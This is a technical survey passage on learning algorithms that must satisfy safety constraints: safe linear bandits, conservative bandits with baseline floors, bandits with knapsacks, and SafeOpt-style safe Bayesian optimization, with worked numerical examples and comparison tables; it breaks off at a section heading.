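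The same bound holds for terminal violation, so the logarithm does not come from checking every interval. The bound also holds if the designer tells the learner that a speed of 0 is safe. Under the strict constraint, that action lies exactly on the limit and leaves no room for trying others. Aggarwal notes that methods that use noisy readings of a fixed constraint to avoid violation with high probability start from a known action that satisfies the constraint with a margin.

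## Bandits that must be safe in every round

Researchers have worked out how to avoid every breach with a noisy meter most fully for linear bandits. An action x is a list of d numbers, the average loss is θ·x and the constraint is μ·x ≤ C. The learner knows the limit C but not the vectors θ and μ, which never change. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, give it a noisy reading of the loss and a noisy reading of the constraint after each action. The constraint reading is

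w_t = μ·x_t + η_t.

The error η_t has mean zero given everything that happened before, and its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all actions in the run must satisfy μ·x ≤ C. Regret measures how much the learner's average losses exceed those of the best action that satisfies the true constraint.

### From one safe action to a safe set

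Before the first reading, the learner knows only what the designer knows. If every action would break the limit under some μ that the designer considers possible, no first action is certain to be safe. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) state in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* that zero violation is achievable only if a safe action is known in advance. In the linear model, this is often the action 0, which means doing nothing. Its constraint value is 0, so its margin is C.

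If the designer also knows that μ has length at most S, then every action of length up to C/S is safe, because μ·x is at most S times the length of x. The learner in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) starts in a small region of this kind and extends the set of permitted actions as readings arrive. Each round has four steps.

1. Compute the matrix V_t = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ over all past rounds s, where I is the identity matrix and λ a small positive number. V_t is large in directions that the learner has tried often. The least-squares estimate of μ is μ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ w_s x_s.
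2. Keep every vector v that fits the data well enough, meaning that (v − μ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (v − μ̂_t) ≤ β_t² for a radius β_t given below. These vectors form an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow in well-tried directions and wide in the others.
3. Admit an action x to the safe set only if v·x ≤ C for every v in the ellipsoid.
4. Choose an action from the safe set and play it.

The third step looks like infinitely many tests, but it reduces to one. Write u_t(x) for √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x), which measures how little the data reveal about direction x. The largest value of v·x over the ellipsoid is μ̂_t·x + β_t·u_t(x), so the learner only has to check that

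μ̂_t·x + β_t·u_t(x) ≤ C.

In the fourth step, the learner has to balance low losses against learning about θ. Amani and colleagues use an optimistic rule, under which the learner picks the safe action with the lowest loss that any plausible θ would give. This favours actions that are either good or poorly understood. Moradipari and colleagues use Thompson sampling, where the learner draws a random θ near its estimate and plays the best safe action for that draw.

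### One event that covers every round

If the ellipsoid contains the true μ in every round, then every action the learner played was safe, because each was tested against all parameter values in the ellipsoid, including μ. This holds whether the learner chose within the safe set optimistically, at random or through faulty code, and even if its policy changed completely over time. It only has to pick from the current safe set before it sees the next reading. It remains to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains μ in all rounds simultaneously.

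Amani and colleagues and Moradipari and colleagues take this from a 2011 theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori and others. The proof is easiest to follow in one dimension, where μ is a single number. After t readings, let Z_t be the sum of x_s·η_s and N_t the sum of x_s². For a fixed number a, imagine a gambler whose wealth is

exp( a·Z_t − a²σ²N_t/2 ).

The gambler starts with wealth 1, and round t multiplies it by exp(a·x_t·η_t − a²σ²x_t²/2). Because the learner fixes x_t before the error η_t occurs, the tail assumption implies that this factor averages at most 1 for any x_t. The gambler therefore has no expected gain, however the learner picks its actions.

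Next, average this wealth over values of a drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/(λσ²). The average also starts at 1 and has no expected gain. With V_t = λ + N_t, it equals

√(λ/V_t) · exp( Z_t²/(2σ²V_t) ).

Let the gambler stop as soon as this reaches 1/δ. The expected wealth at that point is still at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. This step covers all rounds at once. Taking logarithms, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round,

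|Z_t|/√V_t ≤ σ·√( log(V_t/λ) + 2·log(1/δ) ).

The least-squares estimate is off by (Z_t − λμ)/V_t. It follows that √V_t·|μ̂_t − μ| never exceeds

β_t = σ·√( log(V_t/λ) + 2·log(1/δ) ) + S√λ,

which is the radius the learner needs.

The same argument with vectors gives the radius in the two papers, σ·√(d·log((1 + (t−1)L²/λ)/δ)) + S√λ, where L is the length of the longest action. This formula multiplies log(1/δ) by d instead of 2, so the derivation supports it only when the dimension d is at least 2. Checking a learner with one-dimensional actions requires the longer version, which keeps the factor of 2.

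The result holds for all rounds at once, so δ is the risk for the entire run. Testing in every round widens the ellipsoid only through the slowly growing logarithm in β_t. But in the runs where the guarantee fails, the ellipsoid may miss μ for a long time, and the learner may then break the limit repeatedly.

### A machine with an unknown limit

In the running example, the machine's heat at speed x is μx, with a cap of 1/2. The true μ is 1, so the highest permitted speed is 1/2. The learner is given only that μ is at most 2, so it can start at 0.25. Its meter is again off by 1/4 in either direction, so σ = 1/4. We use δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, and the learner always runs at the highest speed in its safe set. The table shows a run in which the meter errors happen to cancel.

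| Readings so far | Highest plausible μ | Highest speed in the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.34 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 1.03 | 0.49 |

For the first 16 rounds, the readings give less information about μ than the designer already had. Then the safe set starts to grow, quickly at first. The speeds differ in other runs, but in at least 95 per cent of runs the learner never exceeds 1/2, however long it runs.

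The learner's regret is about 74 over 1,000 rounds and 250 over 10,000. After t rounds, V_t is roughly t/4, and the learner stays about β_t/√t below the limit. Over T rounds these shortfalls add up to about 2β√T, so regret grows slightly faster than √T because β also grows slowly.

The margin of the known safe action strongly affects how soon the safe set starts to grow. If the cap is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the learner has to start at 0.025. The signal in each reading is then ten times weaker against the same noise, so the safe set starts to grow after about 1,600 rounds instead of 16.

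### When the best action lies on the limit

In one dimension, every reading helps locate the safety limit. With more dimensions, the learner can keep choosing actions that reveal little about the best action x*, and the safe set may then stop growing toward x*. The best action is often on the limit, where no finite amount of data can certify that it is safe.

Amani and colleagues proved the first regret bounds for this kind of safety. Their algorithm deals with the problem by exploring at random before it optimises. Their setting is harder than the one above in that the learner never observes the constraint's value and must infer safety from its losses. It can do so because the constraint depends on the same unknown vector as the loss, through a known matrix.

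The slack of x* is the distance between its constraint value and the limit. If the slack is positive, enough exploration brings the uncertainty about x* below half the slack. From then on, x* is in the safe set, and the learner does as well as one without a safety constraint. This exploration takes a number of rounds proportional to log T divided by the square of the slack, and total regret is of order √T·log T.

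If the slack is zero, x* never enters the safe set, and the learner must use a shrunken version of it. After T′ rounds of exploration, the loss from shrinking is of order 1/√T′ per round, or T/√T′ over the run. Exploration adds a loss of order T′. The two losses are equal when T′ is T^(2/3), and Amani and colleagues prove regret of order T^(2/3)·log T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a √T bound. The worse bound also applies when the slack is positive but the operator doesn't know it. This is the usual case, because the slack depends on the vector the learner is trying to estimate. Amani and colleagues suggest estimating the slack during exploration and stopping early if it is large. This helped in a simulation but has no separate regret proof.

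The earlier work left open whether regret of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable when the best action x* lies on the safety limit. Moradipari and colleagues proved regret of order √T, up to logarithms, wherever x* lies, in the setting with separate constraint readings. Their proof also covers the earlier setting when the known matrix is the identity, so at least in that case the T^(2/3) rate came from the earlier method.

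Their argument works with the shrunken action αx*, where

α = 1 / (1 + 2β_t·u_t(x*)/C).

As long as the ellipsoid contains μ, the worst-case value of any x is at most μ·x + 2β_t·u_t(x). For αx* this is at most α·(C + 2β_t·u_t(x*)), which equals C, so αx* is always in the safe set. Shrinking x* reduces the learner's reward by an amount proportional to u_t(x*), the uncertainty about x*. But the random draw of θ can make x* look better than it is, by an amount also proportional to u_t(x*). If the designer widens the random draws by a factor of 1 + 2LS/C, where S now bounds the lengths of both θ and μ, this apparent gain outweighs the loss from shrinking with some fixed probability in every round. So the learner keeps returning to actions that are either good or informative, without a separate exploration phase.

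The widening also increases the regret bound, which contains the same factor. With L = S = 1, this factor is 5 for a margin of C = 0.5 and 41 for a margin of 0.05. In one simulated problem where the best action was at the safety limit, an optimistic learner that was merely restricted to the safe set had much higher regret than the randomized one.

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) avoids the difficulty by constraining the reward itself. The learner knows a baseline action whose average reward is at least b₀ and must keep its own average reward above a lower threshold b in every round. The best action earns at least b₀, so it always exceeds the threshold by at least b₀ − b. To explore, the learner mixes a safe action with a small share of a random one, and this margin determines how large that share may be. In the paper's simulation, with a threshold at 80 per cent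 of the baseline's reward, the share was 22 per cent. The learner plays the action that looks best only when that action passes the worst-case test and the data are rich enough in every direction. Expected regret is of order √T·log T, and the learner never breached the threshold in 250 simulated runs.

Khezeli and Bitar define safety separately for each round, with its own risk δ_t, and get a guarantee for the whole run by choosing risks that add up to at most δ. But the ellipsoid theorem they use covers all rounds at once, so setting every round's risk to δ already keeps the whole run safe with probability 1 − δ.

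A 2021 paper by Pacchiano and others made the dependence on the margin explicit. As Gangrade and Saligrama summarise this line of work, the regret of methods with zero violation is of order √T times

1 + (reward gap of the safe action)/(margin of the safe action),

where the reward gap is the amount by which the safe action falls short of the best one. A safe action that is 0.5 worse than the best, with a margin of 0.05, gives a factor of 11. Pacchiano and others also showed that some dependence on the margin is unavoidable. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, give their lower bound as the larger of √(AK) and 1/ξ², for A actions, K rounds and a margin of ξ. In the machine example, too, reducing the margin tenfold made the initial wait a hundred times longer. But the upper bounds multiply √K by 1/ξ, whereas in the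 lower bound the margin contributes only a fixed cost that doesn't grow with the run. Kitamura and colleagues list it as an open question whether a learner can do without the multiplication.

### Optimism about the constraint as well

If no safe action is known, or its margin is tiny, a designer can relax the safety test. An action then qualifies if v·x ≤ C for at least one v in the ellipsoid, instead of for all of them. The best action x* qualifies from the start, since it passes for the true μ. The learner will break the limit, but by at most 2β_t·u_t(x_t) in round t, because v·x and μ·x differ by at most 2β_t·u_t(x).

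The total of these amounts is small because each action the learner plays reduces the uncertainty in that action's direction. With λ = 1 and actions of length at most 1, the sum of u_t(x_t) over T rounds is at most √(2dT·log(1 + T/d)), a standard result that Gangrade and Saligrama also use. The hard violation is therefore of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

On the machine, the relaxed test lets the learner start at full speed. If the meter errors cancel again, the learner runs at 1 for five rounds, then slows to 0.54 by round 1,000. Its hard violation is about 65, close to the cautious learner's regret of 74. The uncertainty about the limit is the same in both cases, and the designer chooses only whether the learner is on the safe or unsafe side of the limit while that uncertainty shrinks.

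The relaxed test is hard to compute. The set of actions that pass for some plausible constraint is usually not convex, and Gangrade and Saligrama classify choosing an action as NP-hard in all earlier methods of this type, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their own method replaces the ellipsoid with random draws. In each round, it adds noise to the estimates of the reward and the constraints, then finds the best action for the perturbed problem. It repeats this on the order of log T times and plays the action with the highest perturbed reward. Each repetition adds only linear constraints to the problem of choosing an action, so solving it takes much less computation.

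Gangrade and Saligrama use a single random noise vector, which they add to the reward and subtract from every constraint. A draw that makes the best action look more rewarding therefore also loosens all the constraints on it. If each of the m constraints received its own independent noise, any one of them could cut off the best action, and in small experiments useful draws did become rarer as m grew. With the shared vector, regret and hard violation are both of order √(d³T), up to logarithms, and neither bound includes a margin.

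A variant brings the violation back to zero with high probability when a safe action is available. The learner computes a tentative action from the perturbed problem and moves it towards the safe action until it passes the strict test. The designer doesn't have to supply the margin, because the learner first plays the safe action repeatedly until it can estimate the margin reliably, which takes on the order of one over the margin squared rounds.

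| Method | Known at the start | Regret | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | safe region and positive slack | √T | 0 |
| Amani and colleagues | safe region | T^(2/3) | 0 |
| Khezeli and Bitar | baseline action | √T | 0 |
| Moradipari and colleagues | safe action with margin C | (1 + 2LS/C)·√T | 0 |
| Gangrade and Saligrama, strict | safe action | (1 + gap/margin)·√T | 0 |
| Gangrade and Saligrama, relaxed | that a safe action exists | √T | √T |

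The table leaves out logarithms and the dependence on dimension, and the zeros hold with high probability.

### Expected cost and realized cost

All these guarantees concern an action's average outcome, μ·x, which is what matters if the noise is only measurement error. But if the outcome itself varies from round to round, an action that is safe on average can still do harm in a particular round. For example, a dose with tolerable average toxicity may be too much for a given patient.

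Some versions, like the method of Stradi and colleagues, also average over the learner's own random choices. In the bandit model that Kitamura and colleagues build on, a machine that tossed a coin in every round to choose between speeds 0 and 1 would count as safe, because its average heat would be exactly 1/2.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, constrain the realized cost instead. Their learner sees a description X of the current case, such as a patient's test results, and picks a dose between 0 and 1. The cost is g·(μ·X + ξ), where g is a known increasing function of the dose and ξ is random noise of scale κ. A higher dose thus raises both the average cost and its spread. The cost stays below the threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ if

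g·( μ·X + κ·√(2·log(1/δ)) ) ≤ τ.

The learner replaces μ·X with the highest value its ellipsoid allows, then chooses the dose optimistically within the resulting limit. Regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms, with a factor that grows like 1/τ. A dose of zero is always safe in this model, so the learner starts with a known safe action, although the paper presents needing no prior knowledge of one as an advantage.

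For example, suppose the machine's heat at speed x is x·(1 + ξ), where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/4, the cap is still 1/2, and the learner already knows all this. A constraint on expected heat permits a speed of 0.5, at which the machine overheats in half of all rounds. The formula with δ = 0.05 permits a speed of 0.31, at which the machine overheats in about 0.7 per cent of rounds. This is well below 5 per cent because the formula has to work for any noise with sufficiently light tails.

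This δ applies to each round separately. To have at most a 5 per cent chance of any breach in 1,000 rounds, the designer can divide δ by 1,000, which lowers the speed to 0.24. The reduction is modest because δ enters only through the square root of a logarithm. The regret bound doesn't measure the performance lost to this caution, because the comparator has to obey the same stricter rule.

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their method with one that constrains only the expected cost, at ten thresholds. The realized cost exceeded the threshold in 0.02 per cent of rounds with their method and in 13 to 24 per cent with the other. They also measured regret on NASA data about ageing batteries, with the current as the dose and the temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half the data and treated that model as the truth, so the experiment can't show how the learner would behave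 if temperature did not follow a linear model.

### Safety over whole episodes

In a bandit problem, an action has no effect on later rounds. In a constrained Markov decision process, an episode has H steps, and each action influences the state in which the learner takes the next one. Constraints can apply to every step or to the episode as a whole. Kitamura and colleagues argue that constraining every step can be too strict. For example, a drone may use a lot of energy for a while, as long as it doesn't empty its battery.

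Kitamura and colleagues study a learner that must keep the expected total of some useful quantity, such as remaining charge, above a threshold in each of K episodes. The designer supplies a safe policy whose expected total exceeds the threshold by ξ. At the start, the worst-case test may reject every policy, even the safe one, because the learner has too little data about its effects. In such an episode, the learner follows the safe policy and collects more data. They prove that this happens in at most O(log K/ξ²) episodes.

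In all other episodes, the learner weighs optimistic estimates of the reward against pessimistic estimates of the constrained quantity. It searches for the smallest weight on safety at which the pessimistic estimate meets the threshold. With high probability, no episode's policy falls below the threshold, and the computation doesn't grow with the number of states. The result requires rewards and transition probabilities to be linear in d known features of the state and action.

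The regret bound is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ, up to logarithms. For d = H = 10 and ξ = 1, ignoring constants, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 100 billion episodes. The safety guarantee holds from the first episode, but in any realistic run the theorem doesn't rule out a safe learner that learns almost nothing useful.

Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, require safety at every step. The learner then needs a known safe action in every state it might reach, which is much harder for the designer to supply than the one safe action needed in a bandit problem. The shape of the permitted set also matters more. The methods above extend the safe set outwards from a known action, which works if the straight line from that action to any other stays within the available actions. This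 condition fails for a car merging into traffic, which can safely wait or accelerate hard but would collide if it did anything in between. For such cases, Roknilamouki and colleagues have the learner explore close to the safe action first, until small changes in its estimates no longer cause large changes in the safe set.

Roknilamouki and colleagues also found an error in a 2021 paper by Amani and others on the same problem. The paper's regret proof needed a limit on how many different value functions the learner could arrive at. It used a limit from work without constraints, where the learner always maximises over the same actions. With a safety constraint, the set of actions depends on the data, so that limit doesn't apply. Roknilamouki and colleagues repaired the proof for sets with the straight-line property, but the regret bound is slightly larger. The safety guarantee relies on the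 cost estimates and doesn't use the faulty step.

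## Bandits that must keep to a cumulative floor or budget

A learner that must be safe in every round can't try an action that might turn out badly, even if the operator could easily tolerate one bad result. Many operators care about a running total instead. For example, a company may accept a poor day as long as its revenue to date never falls more than 10 per cent below what its old website would have earned. This constraint is cumulative, but it must hold throughout the run, not only at the end.

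### A floor tied to a baseline

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, gave the learner a default action, the baseline, and K alternatives. Action i earns a mean reward μ_i between 0 and 1, plus noise, and the baseline's mean μ_0 is known. After every round t, the actions a_1, …, a_t played so far must satisfy

μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ_0·t.

The learner's credit is the left side minus the right side. A baseline round adds αμ_0 to the credit, and a round with action i changes it by μ_i − (1 − α)μ_0, which may be negative. The learner doesn't know the alternatives' means, so it tests each step against the worst case.

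1. For each alternative, compute a confidence interval around its average reward so far. After s plays, the interval extends √(2·log(Ks³/δ)/s) to either side. If the lower end is negative, replace it with zero.
2. Pick the action j with the highest upper end.
3. Add up the lower ends for all actions played so far and for j, using μ_0 for baseline rounds, and subtract (1 − α)μ_0·t.
4. If the result is zero or more, play j. Otherwise play the baseline.

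We can prove by induction that this preserves the floor as long as every interval contains the true mean in every round. The credit starts at zero. If the learner plays j, the true credit is at least the worst-case figure from step 3, which passed the test. If it plays the baseline, the credit rises by αμ_0 from a level that was already at least zero. As with the safe sets of linear bandits, the proof holds however the learner picks j.

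Wu and colleagues state that the intervals all hold with probability at least 1 − δ. For the interval width above, however, the failure probabilities of the lower bounds add up to about 1.2δ, so a strict auditor would ask for a slightly smaller δ.

### What one risky round costs

Let α = 0.1 and μ_0 = 0.5, so the floor rises by 0.45 per round. The learner has one alternative to the baseline and knows nothing about it. In the worst case, a round with the alternative earns zero and reduces the learner's surplus over the floor by 0.45, while a baseline round adds 0.05. The learner therefore has to play nine baseline rounds for each risky round. This ratio is (1 − α)/α whatever the baseline earns, so at α = 0.01 it would be 99 baseline rounds for each risky one.

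This amount falls as the learner gathers data. Suppose the alternative's true mean is 0.6, δ = 0.05, and the noise happens to average to zero.

| Risky rounds so far | Baseline rounds so far | Round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 93 | 837 | 930 |
| 200 | 1,143 | 1,343 |
| 400 | 1,394 | 1,794 |
| 621 | 1,468 | 2,089 |

For the first 93 risky rounds, the lower end of the interval stays at zero, so the learner needs the full nine baseline rounds for each one. After round 2,088 it never plays the baseline again. It can stop because the total uncertainty about s risky rounds grows only slightly faster than √s, while their actual credit grows by 0.15 per round and eventually exceeds it.

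In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) used the same comparison to prove that the number of baseline rounds stays below a limit that doesn't depend on T. Their rewards are linear in known features of each action, and their test takes the worst case over a confidence ellipsoid. The limit can still be very large. In four dimensions, with the reward figures of this example and the remaining constants set to 1, it is about 90 million rounds.

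For the learner of Wu and colleagues, the floor adds regret of order K·log T/(αμ_0) to the usual √(KT), up to logarithms. A simpler learner that builds up enough credit for the whole run before exploring freely has its regret multiplied by 1/(αμ_0), which is 20 here. Wu and colleagues also prove that every learner incurs extra regret of order K/(αμ_0) in the worst case, even if the floor only has to hold at the end. Requiring the floor to hold in every round therefore barely changes the worst-case rate.

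The constants are less favorable. In the example, the learner loses about 147 by playing the baseline. The theorem's bound at 10,000 rounds is about 7,360, which is more than the 1,000 a learner would lose by never exploring.

The floor also applies to mean rewards, not to money received. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, realized revenue has a 42 per cent chance of being below the floor at round 10. *Conservative Bandits* has a second version for rewards that an adversary chooses between 0 and 1, with a baseline whose reward is always μ_0. Its learner adds up the rewards it has received and assumes the next one will be zero. This floor holds with certainty, and anyone with a record of the rewards can check it. But the extra regret grows like 1/(αμ_0)², which raises the factor from 20 to 400. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also applies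 the floor to realized rewards, in a setting where the rewards are random.

### Uncertain baselines and newer floors

If the baseline's mean is also unknown, a test that bounds the baseline and the candidate separately can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the data place the baseline's mean between 0.4 and 0.6, and the candidate is the baseline action itself. Comparing the candidate's worst case with 90 per cent of the baseline's best case gives 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14, so the test rejects the candidate. The rejection is wrong, because the action's mean must exceed 90 per cent of itself by at least 0.04.

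Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, bounds this difference directly, using one ellipsoid for both actions. In each round, before it sees the reward, the learner logs a certified credit B_t, which is the previous credit plus a lower bound on the new difference. A second version also recomputes the bound for the whole history from the latest data and keeps the higher figure. As long as the ellipsoid contains the true parameters, both figures are lower bounds on the true credit, and B_t never falls below zero.

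Cheng simulated runs of 200 rounds with α = 0.05, after 20 earlier observations. The table shows how often the learner fell back on the baseline.

| Test | Varied earlier data | Earlier data from the baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| separate bounds | 88% | 94% |
| direct comparison | 19% | 92% |
| direct comparison, recomputed | 0.5% | 12% |

Data from years of running the old policy therefore help much less than data from a few varied trials. None of these learners broke the floor, while a learner without a test broke it in 16 per cent of runs with baseline-only data. The simulated rewards were linear, as the method assumes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

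*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) extends the floor to learners that see only which of two items a user prefers. Over 10,000 rounds, its learners never fell below the floor, while their unconstrained counterparts did in nearly every setting. The researchers had first tuned the confidence widths on separate simulated runs, subject to the constraint, which accounts for some of this success.

Under a percentage floor, the permitted shortfall grows with the number of rounds. With α = 0.1 and a baseline of 0.5, it reaches 50,000 over a million rounds. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected shortfall to order log T, which is about 14 for a million rounds if we ignore constants.

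### No saving up: the stage-wise floor

A cumulative floor lets the learner save credit without limit. In the worked example, the certified credit reaches about 636 by round 10,000, so the learner could then earn nothing for 1,400 rounds in a row without breaking the floor. Terminal violation has the same weakness. Such saving may be acceptable when the reward is revenue, but a patient who gets a poor treatment gains nothing from earlier patients' good results.

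Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, therefore require every single action to have a mean reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's. Like Khezeli and Bitar, who introduced this constraint, they have the learner mix the baseline with a small share ρ of a random direction when the data are too thin to certify anything better. If the baseline earns r and the unknown reward vector has length at most S, the mixture can lower the mean reward by at most ρ(r + S). The share

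ρ = αr/(r + S)

keeps this loss within the permitted αr.

With α = 0.1, r = 0.5 and S = 1, the share is 1/30. Information about a new direction grows with the square of the share, so the learner needs 900 such rounds to learn as much about it as it would from one full-size trial. Under the cumulative floor, a full-size trial required nine baseline rounds.

Moradipari and colleagues prove that the learner needs at most on the order of log T of these near-baseline rounds, compared with √T for Khezeli and Bitar. But their bound grows like 1/α⁴, so halving the tolerance α multiplies it by 16. More recently, *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) keeps the per-round floor while letting several learners cooperate, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) keeps it while sharing what is learned across related tasks.

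### Stopping when the budget runs out

All these learners need a baseline they can fall back on. In *SHPRR* (2026), however, the baseline is an existing policy that the learner cannot play, and the learner has a fixed budget for its realized shortfall against that policy. Without a fallback, the only certain way to prevent further losses is to end the run.

In *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013), each action earns a reward and uses at most one unit of each resource per round. The run ends once the total use of any resource exceeds its budget B. The overshoot is at most one unit, and the operator can avoid it by stopping when any resource has less than one unit left.

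A meter and a switch outside the learner enforce this cap, so it holds for any learner, including a faulty one. It requires no confidence interval, and its only assumption about the environment is the limit of one unit per round. However, stopping must be harmless, as it is for an advertiser who stops bidding when the money runs out but not for a hospital treating patients.

The learner must use its budget well. One of the paper's algorithms keeps a weight for each resource and increases it multiplicatively as the resource is used. In each round, it plays the action with the highest ratio of optimistic reward to weighted resource use. A weight that is too low only wastes budget here, whereas it led to violations in the long-term methods described earlier.

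With m actions, and OPT for the best expected reward of a policy that knows all the distributions, regret is of order

√(m·OPT) + OPT·√(m/B),

up to logarithms, and no learner can improve on this rate. For ten actions and OPT = B = 100, ignoring constants, the bound is 63, so most of the reward may be lost. At OPT = B = 10,000 it is 632, or about 6 per cent.

### Changing conditions and spending plans

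These results assume that the distributions never change. If an adversary controls rewards and costs, worst-case regret grows in proportion to T, as in the earlier spending problem with a budget of T/2. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) instead bounds the ratio of the best fixed strategy's reward to the learner's. It gives an algorithm that achieves a ratio of order log T and proves that no learner can do better on all problems.

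For the spending problem alone, the best ratio is 5/4. A learner that spends 0.4T in the first half earns four fifths of the best fixed strategy's reward whether the second half is good or bad. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) derives the same figure from a simple example. Braverman and colleagues note that later work reached a constant ratio when the budget is a fixed share of T, much like the ρ/(1+ρ) guarantee for long-term constraints.

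Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints*, recover sublinear regret with a spending plan, which sets the expected spending for each round in advance. Advertising platforms such as Meta and Google already supply such plans, based on predicted traffic. The comparator must follow the plan in every round, while the learner may depart from it but must stop spending when less than one unit of the total budget is left.

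Regret is of order √T/ρ_min, up to logarithms, where ρ_min is the smallest amount planned for any round. With half a unit planned for each of a million rounds, this is 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If some rounds have almost no planned spending, a variant that caps the price and tightens the plan slightly has regret of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 over the same million rounds. A poor forecast makes the guarantee less useful, because regret is then measured against a strategy that follows a bad plan, but it doesn't put the budget at risk.

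Braverman and colleagues' method needs no forecast. It divides the run into windows of w rounds and gives each window an equal share of the budget. Its regret against a comparator that may change strategy from one window to the next is of order T/√w + √(wT), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that this rate is nearly the best possible.

### A cap at every round

A learner with only a total budget can use it all early. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) instead requires total spending to stay at or below c·t after every round t. The learner skips round t if its spending so far plus one unit would exceed c·t. Since no action uses more than one unit, the cap holds with certainty.

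A learner that relies on this check alone performs poorly because it keeps reaching the cap and having to skip. The algorithm of Elumar and colleagues deliberately underspends to build up slack for high-cost actions. In their test problem, with c = 0.5 and 500,000 rounds, the formula sets aside about 950 of the 250,000 units once the cost estimates are accurate. Regret is of order K·log T, but the constant grows quickly as any action's average cost approaches c.

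One example is a satellite that stores solar energy in a battery. The cumulative constraint fits this case only if the battery has unlimited capacity. If its capacity is limited, the operator needs a bound on budget violation instead.

### What an observer sees during the run

Each design gives an observer a different figure to watch.

| Design | Figure to watch | When it runs out | What the figure relies on |
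|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on mean rewards | certified credit | baseline round | confidence intervals and a valid reward model |
| Floor on realized rewards | actual credit | baseline round | the baseline's fixed reward |
| Stage-wise floor | worst-case margin of the next action | near-baseline round | confidence ellipsoid |
| Cap at every round | unspent allowance | skipped round | the cost meter |
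| Knapsack, with or without a plan | budget left | end of spending | the cost meter and the switch |

Certified credit near zero is not a warning sign. In the worked example, it stays below half a unit for the first 2,088 rounds because the learner uses credit as soon as it can, while the true credit rises to 166. A high figure deserves more attention because it measures how long the learner could still perform badly without breaching the floor.

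A knapsack budget can only fall. If 40 units are left, the learner can use at most 40 more, whatever it learns next. An operator can make a floor give similar protection by capping the credit the learner can build up. With a cap of 4.5 in the worked example, the learner could earn nothing for at most ten rounds in a row, but it would have to return to the baseline more often.

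## Safe Bayesian optimization and premises that are hard to verify

The safe sets of linear bandits rely on a constraint that is linear in the action, an assumption that fails for many machines. For example, raising one setting of a drone's controller may improve its flight up to a point and then make it shake. Bayesian optimization finds good settings in such cases with few trials. It fits a flexible statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next trial. Safe versions must also keep performance above a minimum level in every trial.

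*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization to tune physical hardware. Researchers have used the safe versions on quadrotors, rotational drives and legged robots. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) also lists uses on the SwissFEL particle accelerator and in electrical brain stimulation against tremor. In controller tuning, the learner usually measures a performance score over one test run, such as how closely the machine followed its intended path.

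### How SafeOpt grows its safe set

Sui and others introduced SafeOpt, the best-known safe method, in 2015. An unknown function f gives the performance of each setting x, and a trial returns f(x) plus noise. Every setting the learner tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h for a given threshold h. The designer supplies at least one safe setting and the Lipschitz constant G, which limits how steeply f can change.

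The model is a Gaussian process, which treats the values of f at any group of settings as jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at x and x′ are correlated. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²) ),

where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Given the readings so far, standard formulas produce an estimate m_t(x) and a standard deviation s_t(x) for every setting. The standard deviation is small near settings the learner has tried and close to 1 far away from them. SafeOpt assumes that f(x) lies in the band

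m_t(x) ± β_t·s_t(x).

Each trial has five steps.

1. Compute the band for every setting on a grid, and keep only the part that overlaps with all earlier bands.
2. Add a setting x′ to the safe set if some safe setting x has a lower bound of at least h + G·|x − x′|.
3. Find the possible maximizers, the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
4. Find the possible expanders, the safe settings where a good enough result would make new settings safe.
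5. Try the maximizer or expander with the widest band.

Under the test in step 2, f stays above h at x′ even if f falls as steeply as G allows on the way there. So if the bands contain f everywhere and in every round, all trials are safe. The learner converges to the best setting it can reach safely, but it never finds any better safe setting that lies beyond an unsafe gap.

### The norm inside β

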